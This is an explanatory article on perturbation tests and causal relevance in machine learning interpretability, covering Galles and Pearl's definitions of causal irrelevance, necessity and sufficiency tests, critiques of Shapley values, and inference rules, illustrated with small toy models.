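# Perturbation-based causal relevance: when an input, feature or training example counts as mattering to a model's output

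## What does it mean for a change to matter to a model's output?

A machine learning model takes an input, such as a loan application or the start of a sentence, and computes an output, such as a decision or the next word. Researchers use a family of methods called perturbation tests to find out what that output depends on. They make a deliberate change to one thing, called a perturbation, then run the model again and compare the two outputs. If the outputs differ, the thing they changed was relevant to the output; otherwise it was irrelevant, at least under the conditions of that test. We call the thing being tested an entity. It may be a feature of the input (such as the applicant's income or a single word), a component inside the model (such as a neuron) or an example in the model's training data.

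The procedure answers a counterfactual question, which asks whether the output would have been different if the input, feature or training example had been different. Philosophers have used the same kind of question to define causes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), David Hume gave the first explicit counterfactual definition of causation in 1748, writing that "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed". David Lewis built a full theory on the idea in 1973. In his theory, if events C and E both happened, E causally depends on C if E would not have happened without C. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) found this reasoning in 26 methods for explaining models, all of which simulate removing input features and measure the effect. They equate it with John Stuart Mill's method of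 difference, which compares two cases that are alike in every respect but one.

### Changing a value and observing it

Counterfactual questions are easy to confuse with questions about prediction. Galles and Pearl (1997), in *Axioms of causal relevance*, illustrate the difference with a sprinkler that usually runs in the dry seasons. Someone who finds the sprinkler on can infer that the season is dry and that it probably did not rain. If she turns it on herself, she makes the pavement wet and slippery but learns nothing about the season or the rain. An intervention, written do(X = x), sets a variable from outside and overrides whatever normally determines it.

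Even in a very small model, an input can predict the output without affecting it. Let the output be a score, computed as 2A + AB, where the inputs A, B and C are each 0 or 1. Suppose that C equals A in all the recorded data. Then C predicts the score very well, since the score is 0 whenever C is 0 and 2 or 3 whenever C is 1. But changing C alone never changes the score, because the formula doesn't use C. When we judge what would have followed from a change, we keep what came before it as it was, which here includes A. Lewis used this rule to exclude what he called backtracking, such as reasoning that if C had been 0, A would have been 0 too, and therefore so would the score.

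Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, consider a model that refuses harmful requests. If a researcher can predict refusal from the activations (the numbers a layer computes), she may conclude that refusal is decodable there, but not that the layer computes it. If she overwrites the activations and the refusal rate changes, she may conclude that intervening there changes refusal under the conditions she tested, but not that she has found *the* refusal mechanism or that the result will hold for new attempts to get around it. Saying that a given change would have made the model refuse a particular prompt is a further claim. With a deterministic model, a tester can rerun that prompt with one value changed. Joshi and colleagues are more doubtful about interventions that nobody has run, and they complain that researchers often report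 purely correlational evidence in causal language.

### The five choices

A tester must choose five things before she can answer "Does B matter to the score?": the entity to test, the value that replaces it, the context (the values at which everything else is held), the output measure, and the rule for deciding whether a difference in that measure is relevant. Covert and colleagues list three choices for removal methods: how to remove a feature, which behaviour of the model to look at, and how to summarise the feature's influence. Listing the entity and the context separately makes it easier to compare tests on inputs with tests on components and training data.

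The table gives the score 2A + AB before and after each single flip. The value of C makes no difference to any row.

| Starting values | Score | Flip A | Flip B | Flip C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A=0, B=0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| A=0, B=1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| A=1, B=0 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| A=1, B=1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

Whether changing an input affects the score can depend on the values of the other inputs. At A=1, B=0, flipping A takes the score from 2 to 0, and flipping B takes it from 2 to 3. At A=0, flipping B does nothing, because the formula multiplies B by A. So A matters in every context, B matters only in some, and C matters in none. A tester who tried B only on inputs with A=0 would conclude that B, like C, never matters.

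Choosing an entity partly means choosing how large a unit to test. Starting from A=0 and B=0, flipping A alone adds 2 points and flipping B alone adds none, but flipping both together adds 3. Inside a neural network, the tester can likewise pick a whole layer, a smaller block within it, or one neuron.

"Removing" an input is ambiguous even when the input has only one alternative value, because the result depends on what replaces it. Take A=1, B=0 again. Overwriting B with 0 changes nothing, since B is already 0. Overwriting it with 0.5, the midpoint of its two values, moves the score to 2.5, and flipping it moves the score to 3. In a language model, the replacement also determines what is being tested. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". Replacing some of the model's activations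 with those recorded on "The Louvre is in" picks out the parts of the network that deal with the landmark. Using activations from an Italian version of the original prompt instead picks out the parts that deal with language, and may not affect recall of the fact. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate behaviour inside models, uses such substitute inputs throughout and notes that the substitute "defines the task to a large extent".

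Whether a change matters also depends on how the output is measured. Suppose the model outputs only a label, "accept" if the score reaches 2 and "reject" otherwise. B then never matters, because it only moves the score between 2 and 3. If the cut-off is 3 instead, the label at A=1, B=0 is "reject", and flipping B changes it to "accept". Flipping A lowers the score from 2 to 0 but doesn't change the label, so A appears not to matter even though it has the larger effect on the score. When a model draws its answer at random from a probability distribution, as language models often do, a single changed answer may be due to chance, so it is better to compare probabilities. Lewis similarly revised his account of causal dependence for chancy events, so that an effect depends on a cause if the effect would have been much less likely without it.

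A tester may call an entity relevant if changing it makes a difference in the one case at hand, in at least one possible case, or on average. Measured by the score, 2A + AB, B is irrelevant under the first rule when A=0 but relevant under the second, because changing it moves the score when A=1. Averaged over the four rows, changing B moves the score by 0.5 points, against 2.5 for A. These averages depend on how often each combination of inputs occurs. If only one input in a hundred had A=1, the figure for B would fall to 0.01. In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) define irrelevance at three ranges. A feature is globally irrelevant if the model's function does not depend on it anywhere, locally irrelevant if the function does not depend on it near a given input, and irrelevant at a point if the derivative there is zero. For smooth functions, each condition implies the next,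 but not the reverse. If A and B could take any real value, the derivative of 2A + AB with respect to B would be A, so B would be irrelevant at any point where A=0, although it matters elsewhere.

Some rules fall in between. With the cut-off at 3 and A=B=0, flipping either A or B alone leaves the label unchanged, but flipping B changes it once A is 1. *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (2026) describes a responsibility measure based on how many other features must change before changing a given feature flips the label. The method needs only the model's inputs and outputs, so a tester can apply it without seeing the model's internals.

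### Necessity and sufficiency

All the tests so far are necessity tests, which remove or alter an entity and check whether the output is preserved. A sufficiency test instead keeps or restores only that entity, lets everything else vary or stay corrupted, and checks whether the output is preserved or returns.

When A=1 and B=1, the score is 3. Suppose the output of interest is "the score is at least 2". Setting A to 0 brings the score below 2, and holding A at 1 keeps it at 2 or above whatever the values of B and C, so A=1 is both necessary and sufficient. If the output of interest is "the score is exactly 3", A=1 and B=1 are both necessary, but neither is sufficient alone.

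An entity can also be sufficient without being necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a component that switches on if either of two earlier components, A or B, is on. Corrupting A alone does not change the output, because B still switches the component on, so a necessity test misses A. But corrupting both and then restoring A brings the output back. If the component instead needs both A and B, corrupting either one breaks the output, and restoring only one after corrupting both does not repair it. A researcher who runs only one kind of test will miss parts of the mechanism, and which parts she misses depends on how the components are connected, which she does not yet know.

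*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that, in a simplified network, whether a component passes the sufficiency test depends on how its values on two inputs differ, while its necessity depends on its value on one of them. Neither quantity limits the other without further assumptions.

Necessity and sufficiency both come in degrees. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) measures necessity by how often the output changes when only the feature changes, and sufficiency by how often the output stays the same when the feature is held fixed and everything else varies. A feature with no effect can still have a sufficiency above zero. In the running example, with all inputs equally likely, "the score is at least 2" holds in half of all cases, so holding C at 1 preserves it half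 the time even though C does nothing. This becomes clear only by comparison with C=0, which also preserves it half the time.

They then applied the two tests to the features that two popular explanation methods rank highest. LIME fits a simple linear model to a classifier's behaviour near one input. SHAP uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. On data about incomes and loans, the top-ranked features were often neither necessary nor sufficient for the prediction. In two of the three datasets, changing the features outside the top three produced more altered predictions than changing any of the top three. This may be partly because the remaining features usually form the larger group. But predictions were also easy to change with a top-ranked feature held fixed, which is harder to explain away.

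### Yes or no, and how much

Relevance, as defined so far, is a yes-or-no property, while an attribution score is the amount of an output credited to an entity. Raskutti and colleagues connect the two by requiring a measure that is never negative and equals zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant. One such measure is the largest change in the output that flipping an input can produce. In 2A + AB, it is 3 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C.

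Many scores in use lack this property. For example, a model might output 1 if exactly one of A and B is 1, and 0 otherwise. Raising A from 0 to 1 then raises the output by 1 when B=0 and lowers it by 1 when B=1. The two signed effects average to zero, even though A matters whether B is 0 or 1.

Shapley values can disagree with relevance in both directions. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that in some classifiers an irrelevant feature gets a nonzero score, and in others a relevant feature gets a score of zero. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) adds a decision tree in which the feature with the largest absolute score is irrelevant to the prediction. Both papers conclude that such scores will mislead people who use them to make decisions. A defender could reply that the two need not agree, because a Shapley value averages a feature's contribution over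 many combinations of the other features, while the papers judge relevance for one given prediction. That is a fair point, but it does not help a loan officer who takes the highest score to mean that the feature mattered to this applicant.

### Inputs, components and training data

Researchers have mostly studied inputs, features and training examples in separate communities with separate vocabularies. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* that the methods differ mainly in which kind of entity they credit for the output, and that all three communities use the same techniques: perturbation, gradients (derivatives, which estimate the effect of a small change without making it) and linear approximation.

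| | Input features | Internal components | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | Cover part of an image with a grey square | Overwrite an activation | Leave an example out and retrain |
| Gradients | Derivative of the output with respect to each pixel | Derivative times the change in activation | Compare the gradients of training and test examples |
| Linear approximation | Fit a linear model to inputs with features missing | Predict the effect of removing components by adding up scores | Predict the output from which examples were in the training set |

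Because the columns share techniques, they also share problems. Perturbing one element at a time overlooks interactions, and results can vary with the random seed. Zhang and colleagues also report the opposing view, that each field has its own purposes and gains from developing separately, and they concede that some methods fit none of the three rows. Their case for treating the fields together is strongest for the arithmetic. It is weaker for the choice of replacement value, because a training example can be left out of a dataset, but a pixel has to have some colour.

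The largest practical difference is in how a tester makes the change. To flip A in 2A + AB, she recomputes the formula with a new value for A. To test a component, she overwrites it for a single run. Neither test requires retraining the model. A training example doesn't appear in the formula and influences the output only through the coefficients that training produced, such as the 2 in front of A. To measure that influence, the tester has to remove the example, train again and compare the two models, whereas a test on an input compares two runs of one model. Leave-one-out testing of every example in a dataset of a million requires a million further training runs. Training also usually involves random choices, so two models can differ even when they learned from identical data, and the tester has to separate that variation from the effect of the missing example.

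## How did Galles and Pearl define causal relevance?

Galles and Pearl wanted to define precisely what it means to say "changing X will not affect Y once Z is held constant". For example, an experimenter might find that a rat's diet does not affect tumour growth when the rat's exercise is held constant. X, Y and Z can each be one variable or several, and Z can be empty. Galles and Pearl trace the idea to the philosophers I. J. Good, Patrick Suppes and Wesley Salmon, who tried to explain cause and effect through probabilities and saw that causal relevance differs from statistical relevance. Galles and Pearl thought this work provided ways to check claims of relevance against a known probability distribution and a known order of events, but no definition that could be used in computation. They started instead from the mechanisms that produce each variable's value.

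### From equations to counterfactuals

Galles and Pearl first define a structural causal model, which has three parts: background variables U, whose values are determined outside the model; variables V, whose values are determined inside it; and a function for each variable in V that computes its value from the background variables and the other variables in V. The inputs to this function are that variable's direct causes.

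The score from the previous section fits this form. Let A = u1, B = u2, C = A and S = 2A + AB, where S is the score. The values of u1 and u2 determine all the others. Galles and Pearl require the equations to have exactly one solution in every background state. They allow feedback between variables if it meets this condition. They exclude, for example, a pair of switches that are each on exactly when the other is on or u is on, because when u is off the equations have two solutions, one with both switches on and one with both off.

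The intervention do(X = x) replaces the equation for X with X = x and leaves every other equation unchanged. The result is called a submodel, and the effect of the action is whatever follows from the submodel. Galles and Pearl compare this to an engineer who connects the output of a logic gate to ground, so that the voltage there is 0 whatever the gate's inputs. People understand instructions as requests for the smallest change needed (a child told to clean his face does not ask for a razor), so Galles and Pearl replace as few equations as possible.

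In the score model, do(C = 0) replaces the equation C = A and has no effect on A or the score. Suppose instead that A copies C, so that the equations are C = u1 and A = C. The recorded data would look the same, but do(C = 0) would set both A and the score to 0. So whether C matters depends on the equation for A as well as the formula for the score. If we hold A fixed, C can't affect the score in either model. This is why a statement of irrelevance has to name Z, the set of variables held fixed.

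The potential response Y_x(u) is the value that Y takes in the submodel for X = x when the background state is u. If we also hold Z at z, we write Y_xz(u). Galles and Pearl interpret the counterfactual phrase "the value that Y would have obtained, had X been x" as the potential response. For instance, when u1 = 1 and u2 = 0, the score is 2, but it would have been 3 had B been 1. The potential response exists even for values that X would not otherwise take in that background state, because the intervention removes the equation that rules them out. Galles and Pearl suggest reading "modification" for "action" if one objects that nobody could carry out some of these actions ("if I were young").

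### Two definitions of irrelevance

To bring in chance, Galles and Pearl attach a probability to each background state. The probability that Y would equal y under do(X = x) is the total probability of the states in which Y_x(u) = y. X is then probabilistically irrelevant to Y given Z (their Definition 7) if

for all x, x', y and z: P(y | do(z), do(x)) = P(y | do(z), do(x')).

This means that if we hold Z fixed at any value, changing X does not change the probability of any value of Y.

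The deterministic version, Definition 13, has no probabilities and one more variable. X is causally irrelevant to Y given Z if, for every set W of variables outside X, Y and Z,

for all u, z, x, x' and w: Y_xzw(u) = Y_x'zw(u).

This means that Y stays the same whichever value we give X, in every background state, with Z held at any value and any further variables held at any values. Bonet (2013), in *A Calculus for Causal Relevance*, states the same condition more compactly by requiring the two responses to be the same function of the background state. *Teaching Transformers Causal Reasoning through Axiomatic Training* (2024) adapts Definition 7, and *Agent Incentives* (2021) uses Definition 13 in proofs about the incentives of AI agents.

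Deterministic irrelevance implies probabilistic irrelevance. If changing X leaves Y the same in every background state, it also leaves Y's overall probabilities the same, however likely each state is. The reverse does not hold, as Galles and Pearl show with a fair coin. U is the result of the toss, X copies U, and Y is 1 when X equals U and 0 otherwise.

| Coin (U) | Y with no intervention | Y under do(X = 0) | Y under do(X = 1) |
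|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Probability that Y = 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Y equals 1 half the time whether X is set to 0 or to 1, so X is irrelevant by Definition 7. But whichever way the coin lands, switching X flips Y, so X is relevant by Definition 13. An experimenter who assigned X at random and counted how often Y was 1 would find no difference between her two groups. To see the effect, she would have to try both values of X on the same toss.

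She could also compare either group with cases she had left alone, where Y is always 1. Galles and Pearl point out that Definition 7 compares two set values of X with each other, and that this is weaker than requiring that setting X leave the probability of Y unchanged. A tester who compares two replacement values can therefore miss an effect that she would have caught by comparing either one with the original. Definition 13 doesn't have this gap, because forcing X to the value it would have had anyway changes nothing, so the original run is already among the runs being compared.

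### Why the definition covers every context

Under Definition 13, the tester must also try every way of holding other variables fixed. Galles and Pearl justify this requirement with a model in which X affects Y along two paths that cancel out. Suppose w = x and y = x − w + u2. Raising x from 0 to 1 also raises w from 0 to 1, so y equals u2 both times. But if we hold w at 0, y equals x + u2, so the same change in x raises y by 1. Without the requirement, x would count as irrelevant to y, even though it appears in the equation for y.

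Galles and Pearl treat relevance as a property of how the mechanisms fit together, not of the response to a particular set of actions. One could object that x is irrelevant for somebody who can only set x, since she will never move y and may not care why. But their approach is useful when the system may change. If someone later removes or repairs whatever computes w, x will start to affect y, and a tester who had recorded x as irrelevant would then be wrong. Under Definition 7, which has no clause about W, x is irrelevant to y when Z is empty and relevant when Z is w.

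### Causal and informational relevance

If we observe X and Z instead of intervening on them, Definition 7 becomes the standard definition of conditional independence in probability theory. Galles and Pearl call this informational irrelevance, meaning that once we know Z, learning X gives us no new information about Y.

Unlike informational relevance, causal relevance is not symmetric. Learning that the sprinkler is on gives us reason to expect a wet pavement, and vice versa. But turning on the sprinkler wets the pavement, while pouring water on the pavement does not affect the sprinkler. Finding the sprinkler on tells us about the season, but turning it on ourselves does not, because doing so deletes the equation that links the sprinkler to the season.

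If we only observe X, the overall probability of Y must lie between its lowest and highest probability across the values of X, because it is a weighted average of them. This may not hold if we set X by intervention. In the coin model, Y = 1 is certain if nobody interferes, but has a probability of 0.5 whichever value we set X to.

Galles and Pearl also give an example from economics, in which demand for a product depends on its price, on household income and on influences that nobody has measured. The price in turn depends on demand and on wages. They ask for the expected demand in three cases:

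- someone fixes the price at a given level;
- someone reports that the price is at that level;
- the price is at that level now, and we want to know what demand would have been at another price.

Suppose that price has no effect on demand, but demand helps to set the price. We then learn nothing about demand by fixing the price, but we do learn something by observing a reported price, because it carries information about the unmeasured influences. In the third case, we use the current price to estimate those influences, then change the price and keep the estimate. A perturbation test on a deterministic model is an easier version of the third case, because the tester already has the input and has nothing to estimate.

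### Causal phrases as changes of quantifier

Galles and Pearl can define several everyday causal phrases within one model by changing whether a statement covers some values, all values or probable values.

| Phrase | What must hold |
|---|---|
| X is a cause of Y | In some background state, two values of X give different values of Y |
| X is a cause of Y in context Z = z | The same, with Z held at z |
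| X is a direct cause of Y | The same, with all the other variables held at some set of values |
| X = x may have caused Y = y | Both are true, and in some background state that fits them, another value of X would have changed Y |
| X = x, which nobody observed, is a likely cause of Y = y | Y = y is true, and it is probable, given this, that X = x would produce it and another value of X would not |
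| Y = y occurred despite X = x | Both are true, and setting X to x makes Y = y improbable |

The first three phrases differ in what we hold fixed. The others depend on what has happened and how much we know about the background. *From Causal Models To Counterfactual Structures* (Halpern, 2011) uses the example of a forest that catches fire if lightning strikes or an arsonist drops a match. Someone who knows only that lightning struck and the forest burned can say that the lightning may have caused the fire, since there may have been no match. In the earlier pavement example, the pavement might stay dry "despite" the rain because someone had covered it with a plastic sheet. The list does not settle what caused a particular fire when there was both lightning and a match, a problem known as actual causation.

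Taken literally, the list makes x a direct cause of y but not "a cause" of y in the model with the cancelling paths, because the definition of "a cause" doesn't allow other variables to be held fixed. Relevance under Definition 13 is broader than either. When Z is empty, X is relevant to Y exactly when it is a cause of Y in at least one context. Bonet proves that X is a direct cause of Y exactly when X stays relevant to Y whichever other variables we hold fixed.

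### Comparison with Lewis's closest worlds

David Lewis judges counterfactuals by comparing possible worlds. In his account, "if A were so, B would be so" is true if B holds in all the worlds closest to ours in which A holds. He says very little about what makes one world closer than another, beyond requiring that no world be closer to ours than ours is to itself. Galles and Pearl use equations to determine which world is closest. They treat a world as a list of values for all variables, including background variables. The closest world in which X = x is the one that has the same background values as ours and solves the submodel.

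In Halpern's forest fire example, what happens in the closest world without the match depends on the equations. Suppose there was lightning, a match and a fire. If either lightning or a match is enough to start a fire, the closest world without the match still has a fire. If the wood is so wet that a fire needs both, the closest world without the match has no fire.

Galles and Pearl conclude that, for models without feedback, causal models put no restrictions on counterfactuals beyond those that Lewis imposes. Halpern finds this correct in a sense but rejects their argument for it. He proves that models without feedback correspond to a subclass of Lewis's structures, with the same statements true in both. Galles and Pearl had set aside one of Lewis's axioms because it deals with conditions of the form "if A or B were so", which their language cannot express. But Halpern shows that a proof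 may need such an axiom even when the statement to be proved contains no "or". For some models with feedback, the two frameworks differ even if the equations always have a unique solution.

An ordinary feedforward network passes values only from input to output, with no feedback, so the choice of framework makes little difference for such networks. However, *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) notes that many of Lewis's structures can fit the same causal model, because the equations determine closeness only for the statements they cover. They don't cover "if the applicant's income or her age had been different", for example, so a tester has to decide which of the two to change, and to what, before running the test.

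### What the definition demands of a tester

A trained network fits the definition easily because its program already consists of equations. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), the input to a small network is the background, the activations of two hidden layers and the output are the variables in V, and each layer's computation is an equation. Setting a neuron to zero is an intervention as Galles and Pearl define it, because it replaces the neuron's equation. They define interventions only for variables that have equations, so to test an input feature we add a variable that copies it from the background, as A copies u1 in the score model. The network's weights are part of the functions, so testing a training example requires a larger model with an equation for how training turns data into weights.

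*The Hydra Effect* (2023) states this idea as "the compute graph is the causal graph". It adds that this describes the network's own workings and does not mean that networks learn causal models of their training data. If a language model draws its answers at random, we can count the random numbers as part of the background too. Definition 13 then requires the answer to stay the same for every draw, while Definition 7 only requires each answer's probability to stay the same.

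To show that something is relevant, a tester only needs to find one background state and one context in which two of its values give different outputs. This is so easy in a neural network that the result is not very informative. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) observes that interventions on single neurons reveal a causal link to every neuron downstream, which only reproduces the network's architecture. A useful test has to establish something narrower, such as whether a neuron matters for a certain kind of input, or how much it matters.

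Showing irrelevance is much harder. Sometimes the causal graph is enough to show it. If every path from X to Y passes through Z, then X is irrelevant to Y given Z. In a language model that reads from left to right, for example, a later word has no path to the model's prediction at an earlier position. If a path avoids Z, the tester has to rule out an effect in every context.

*Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) proves that deciding whether a feature is redundant on every input is coNP-complete even for a perceptron, which adds up weighted features and outputs 1 if the total reaches a threshold. Anyone can quickly check a single case in which the feature matters, but nobody knows a method that quickly rules out all such cases for every perceptron. Suppose three features have weights 4, 6 and 10, a fourth has weight 1, and each feature is either 0 or 1. If the threshold is 15, the fourth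 feature matters when the others add up to 14, which they do when only the features with weights 4 and 10 are on. If the threshold is 13, the fourth feature never matters, because no combination of 4, 6 and 10 adds up to 12. Checking this example takes only eight combinations, but with forty other features there would be more than a trillion.

That result concerns only inputs, but Definition 13 also covers every way of fixing the activations inside a network, including combinations that no input would produce. A neuron could count as relevant solely because of such a combination, which seems too strict for a tester who only wants to know how the network behaves in use. The tester can restrict the test to inputs and activations that actually occur, but a finding of irrelevance then holds only within that range. Most testers try only a sample of inputs with one or two replacement values and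 hold nothing else fixed, which can establish relevance but not irrelevance.

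## What can be inferred from one finding of relevance to another?

Suppose an experimenter holds a rat's exercise constant, changes its diet and finds no effect on tumour growth. She then holds diet constant, changes exercise and again finds no effect. Galles and Pearl would like her to be able to conclude that diet will still have no effect if she controls only diet and leaves exercise uncontrolled. This conclusion follows if "no effect" means that no individual rat's tumour would change (the deterministic definition), but not if it means only that the proportion of rats with tumours stays the same (the probabilistic definition). Under the probabilistic definition, diet alone may determine which rats get tumours.

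With rules for such inferences, researchers who have some experimental results but no full model of the system could tell which further changes they can rule out as irrelevant and which they still have to test.

### The candidate rules

We write (X ↛ Y | Z) for "X is irrelevant to Y when we hold Z fixed", and XW for X and W taken together. Galles and Pearl adapt their candidate rules from the known rules for conditional independence in probability theory. Five of them are:

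- Right-decomposition: if (X ↛ YW | Z), then (X ↛ Y | Z) and (X ↛ W | Z). If changing X has no effect on Y and W considered jointly, it has no effect on either one separately.
- Left-decomposition: if (XW ↛ Y | Z), then (X ↛ Y | Z) and (W ↛ Y | Z). If changing X and W together cannot affect Y, changing only one of them cannot either.
- Strong union: if (X ↛ Y | Z), then (X ↛ Y | ZW) for any W. If X is irrelevant to Y, it stays irrelevant when we hold more variables fixed.
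- Right-intersection: if (X ↛ Y | ZW) and (X ↛ W | ZY), then (X ↛ YW | Z). If X does not affect Y when we fix W, and does not affect W when we fix Y, it does not affect the pair.
- Left-intersection: if (X ↛ Y | ZW) and (W ↛ Y | ZX), then (XW ↛ Y | Z). If X does not affect Y when we fix W, and W does not affect Y when we fix X, then changing both does not affect Y.

For probabilistic irrelevance, they found only two rules that hold in every model, right-decomposition and left-intersection (their Theorem 8). For deterministic irrelevance, Theorem 14 lists all five rules as holding in every model, but it is wrong about right-decomposition, which fails in a small model given below.

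Strong union follows from the deterministic definition, which already covers every way of holding further variables fixed. Informational irrelevance does not obey strong union. Knowing the result of one coin toss doesn't help us predict another, but if we also know whether the two coins match, we can work out the second result from the first.

### Left-intersection and the rats

Let X be diet, W exercise and Y tumour growth. To prove left-intersection for probabilities, we take any two combinations of diet and exercise, (x, w) and (x', w'), and get from one to the other by changing one thing at a time:

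P(y | do(x), do(w)) = P(y | do(x'), do(w)) = P(y | do(x'), do(w')).

The first step changes only diet, with exercise fixed at w, so the probability of a tumour stays the same by the first premise. The second step changes only exercise, with diet fixed at x', so the probability again stays the same by the second premise. Any two combinations of diet and exercise therefore give the same probability of a tumour, which is what the rule claims. If Z must also be held fixed, we keep it at the same value throughout. For the deterministic version, we replace the probability with the response of a single rat and repeat the argument for every background state and every context.

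The experimenter now knows that it makes no difference which combination of diet and exercise she imposes. To learn what happens when she imposes only the diet and the rats exercise as they please, she also needs left-decomposition. Suppose a rat would exercise for an amount w on diet x and w' on diet x'. Forcing a variable to the value it would have had anyway changes nothing, a property that Galles and Pearl call composition. So the rat's tumour on diet x with free exercise is the same as under the imposed combination (x, w). By left-intersection, it is also the same under (x', w'), and so, by composition again, on diet x' with free exercise. The same argument applies to every rat, so changing the diet alone makes no difference to any rat's tumour.

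This argument applies to individual rats. It fails for proportions of rats because rats differ in how much they would exercise, and the causes of that difference may also affect their tumours.

### When two findings of irrelevance mislead

Galles and Pearl give a counterexample with a fair coin U. X and W both copy U, and Y is 1 if an odd number of X, W and U are 1. To apply this to the rats, suppose half of them carry a gene. Left alone, carriers choose a rich diet and exercise heavily, and the others do neither. A rat gets a tumour if it has an odd number of these three things: the gene, a rich diet and heavy exercise.

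| Experiment | Tumour rate on a plain diet | Tumour rate on a rich diet |
|---|---|---|
| Rats exercise as they please | 0 | 1 |
| Exercise held low | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Exercise held high | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the experimenter sets only the diet, each rat's exercise still matches its gene. The gene and the exercise together add either zero or two to the count, so a rat gets a tumour exactly when its diet is rich. If she also sets the exercise, it need no longer match the gene, and half the rats on each diet get tumours. Diet and exercise play the same role in the model, so exercise has no effect on the tumour rate when she also sets diet, but fully determines which rats get tumours when she doesn't. Both of her premises are therefore true, but her conclusion about diet is badly wrong.

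The example also shows that changing X and changing W can each affect Y even when changing both together cannot. Galles and Pearl find this extremely counterintuitive and admit that a simple real-life case is hard to find.

Under the deterministic definition, the experimenter would not have accepted the first premise, because with exercise held low, switching from a plain to a rich diet gives tumours to the rats without the gene and prevents them in the carriers. The two effects cancel in the overall rate, as in the earlier coin model. She could also save the inference with a stronger second premise, that forcing exercise leaves the tumour rate the same as with free exercise. But to check that, she would have to measure the tumour rate on each diet with free exercise, which is the experiment she hoped to avoid.

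A second rat problem concerns right-intersection. Suppose that the temperature of the cage has no effect on a rat's activity when its diet is held constant, and no effect on its choice of diet when its activity is held constant. Under the deterministic definition, temperature then has no effect on activity when diet is left alone, even if diet and activity influence each other. Suppose that a rat settles at diet d and activity a at one temperature. The two premises imply that, at another temperature, holding its diet at d would still lead to activity a, and holding its activity at a would still lead to diet d. So d and a also satisfy all the equations at the new temperature. Since the equations have only one solution, the rat will settle there.

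Galles and Pearl call this last step reversibility. It can fail when a model leaves out something that matters. Suppose two players each copy the other's last move. Forcing either to cooperate makes the other cooperate, but doesn't guarantee that they would have cooperated from the start. The step is valid if the model includes their previous moves.

Under the probabilistic definition, the temperature inference fails much as the first did. Suppose that a rat's diet always matches its appetite, which is hidden and is high in half the rats, and that a rat is active if exactly one or all three of temperature, diet and appetite are high. When the rats choose their own food, diet and appetite cancel out, so a rat is active exactly when temperature is high. If the experimenter fixes diet instead, half the rats are active at any temperature.

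This model is also a counterexample to a common inference about intermediate steps, that if X affects Y but stops affecting it when we hold Z fixed, then Z must affect Y. Fixing diet removes the effect of temperature on the proportion of active rats. But if we change only diet, and temperature is high or low with equal chance, half the rats are active whichever diet we choose.

The inference is valid for single runs of a deterministic system. Suppose that changing an input of a neural network changes its output, but the output stays the same if we hold a certain component at its original value. Then, with the new input, the output depends on whether we hold the component or let it change, so the component matters. One input and one replacement are enough to establish this.

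Probabilities from one experiment can still limit those from another. Galles and Pearl prove that in any model

P(y | do(x), do(z)) ≥ P(y, z | do(x)).

In the gene example, half the rats on a rich diet exercise heavily of their own accord and get tumours. If the experimenter forces all rats on that diet to exercise heavily, nothing changes for this half, so the tumour rate must be at least 0.5, and in this model it is exactly 0.5.

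### Stability and paths

People's intuitions about causes are much richer than the two rules that hold for probabilities. Galles and Pearl offer two explanations. People may think of causes deterministically, or they may rarely meet models like the ones above in everyday life. To explore the second possibility, they call a finding of irrelevance stable if it still holds after any change to the form of the equations that leaves each equation's inputs the same. A model is stable if all its findings of irrelevance are stable.

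The gene model is not stable. If we replace "an odd number" with "at least one", a rich diet raises the tumour rate from 0.5 to 1 when exercise is held low. By contrast, all monotonic linear systems are stable.

In a stable model, X is probabilistically irrelevant to Y given Z exactly when every directed path from X to Y passes through Z (Theorem 11). A directed path follows the arrows of the causal graph from causes to their effects. If every such path passes through Z, X is irrelevant to Y given Z in any model, because we can substitute the other equations into the equation for Y until only Z and the background variables remain.

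The other half depends on stability. Suppose some path from X to Y avoids Z. We can replace each equation along the path with one that gives 1 whenever any of its inputs is 1, and choose the remaining equations so that Y is not always 1. Setting X to 1 then forces Y to be 1, so X matters in the new model. If X was irrelevant in the original model, that irrelevance was not stable.

For a stable model, the experimenter's first conclusion about the rats is correct. Her two findings mean that every path from diet to tumours passes through exercise, and every path from exercise to tumours passes through diet. Suppose there were a path from diet to tumours. The part of it that starts at the last appearance of either diet or exercise would reach tumours without passing through the other, which contradicts one of the two findings. So there is no path from diet to tumours.

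A trained neural network may not be stable. In the earlier perceptron, the feature with weight 1 has a direct path to the output whatever the threshold, but whether it matters depends on the threshold. Its irrelevance therefore comes from the values of the weights and threshold, not from the connections. If networks were stable, a tester could find out what is irrelevant from the network's diagram, without running anything.

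### Why relevance is not transitive

Even under the deterministic definition, A can affect B and B can affect C without A affecting C. Causal relevance differs in this way from paths in a graph, where a path from A to B and a path from B to C always join to make a path from A to C. In Galles and Pearl's example, x and u2 are each 0 or 1, w = x + 2u2, and y is 1 if w is greater than 1 and 0 otherwise. Here x affects w and w affects y, but x does not affect y, because w is greater than 1 exactly when u2 is 1, whatever the value of x.

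| u2 | x | w | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Changing x always changes w by 1. Changing w can change y, for example if we set w to 2 instead of 0. But changing x never changes y, because it only moves w between 0 and 1 or between 2 and 3, and y depends only on whether w is at least 2. Holding w fixed doesn't reveal an effect either, since x affects nothing except w.

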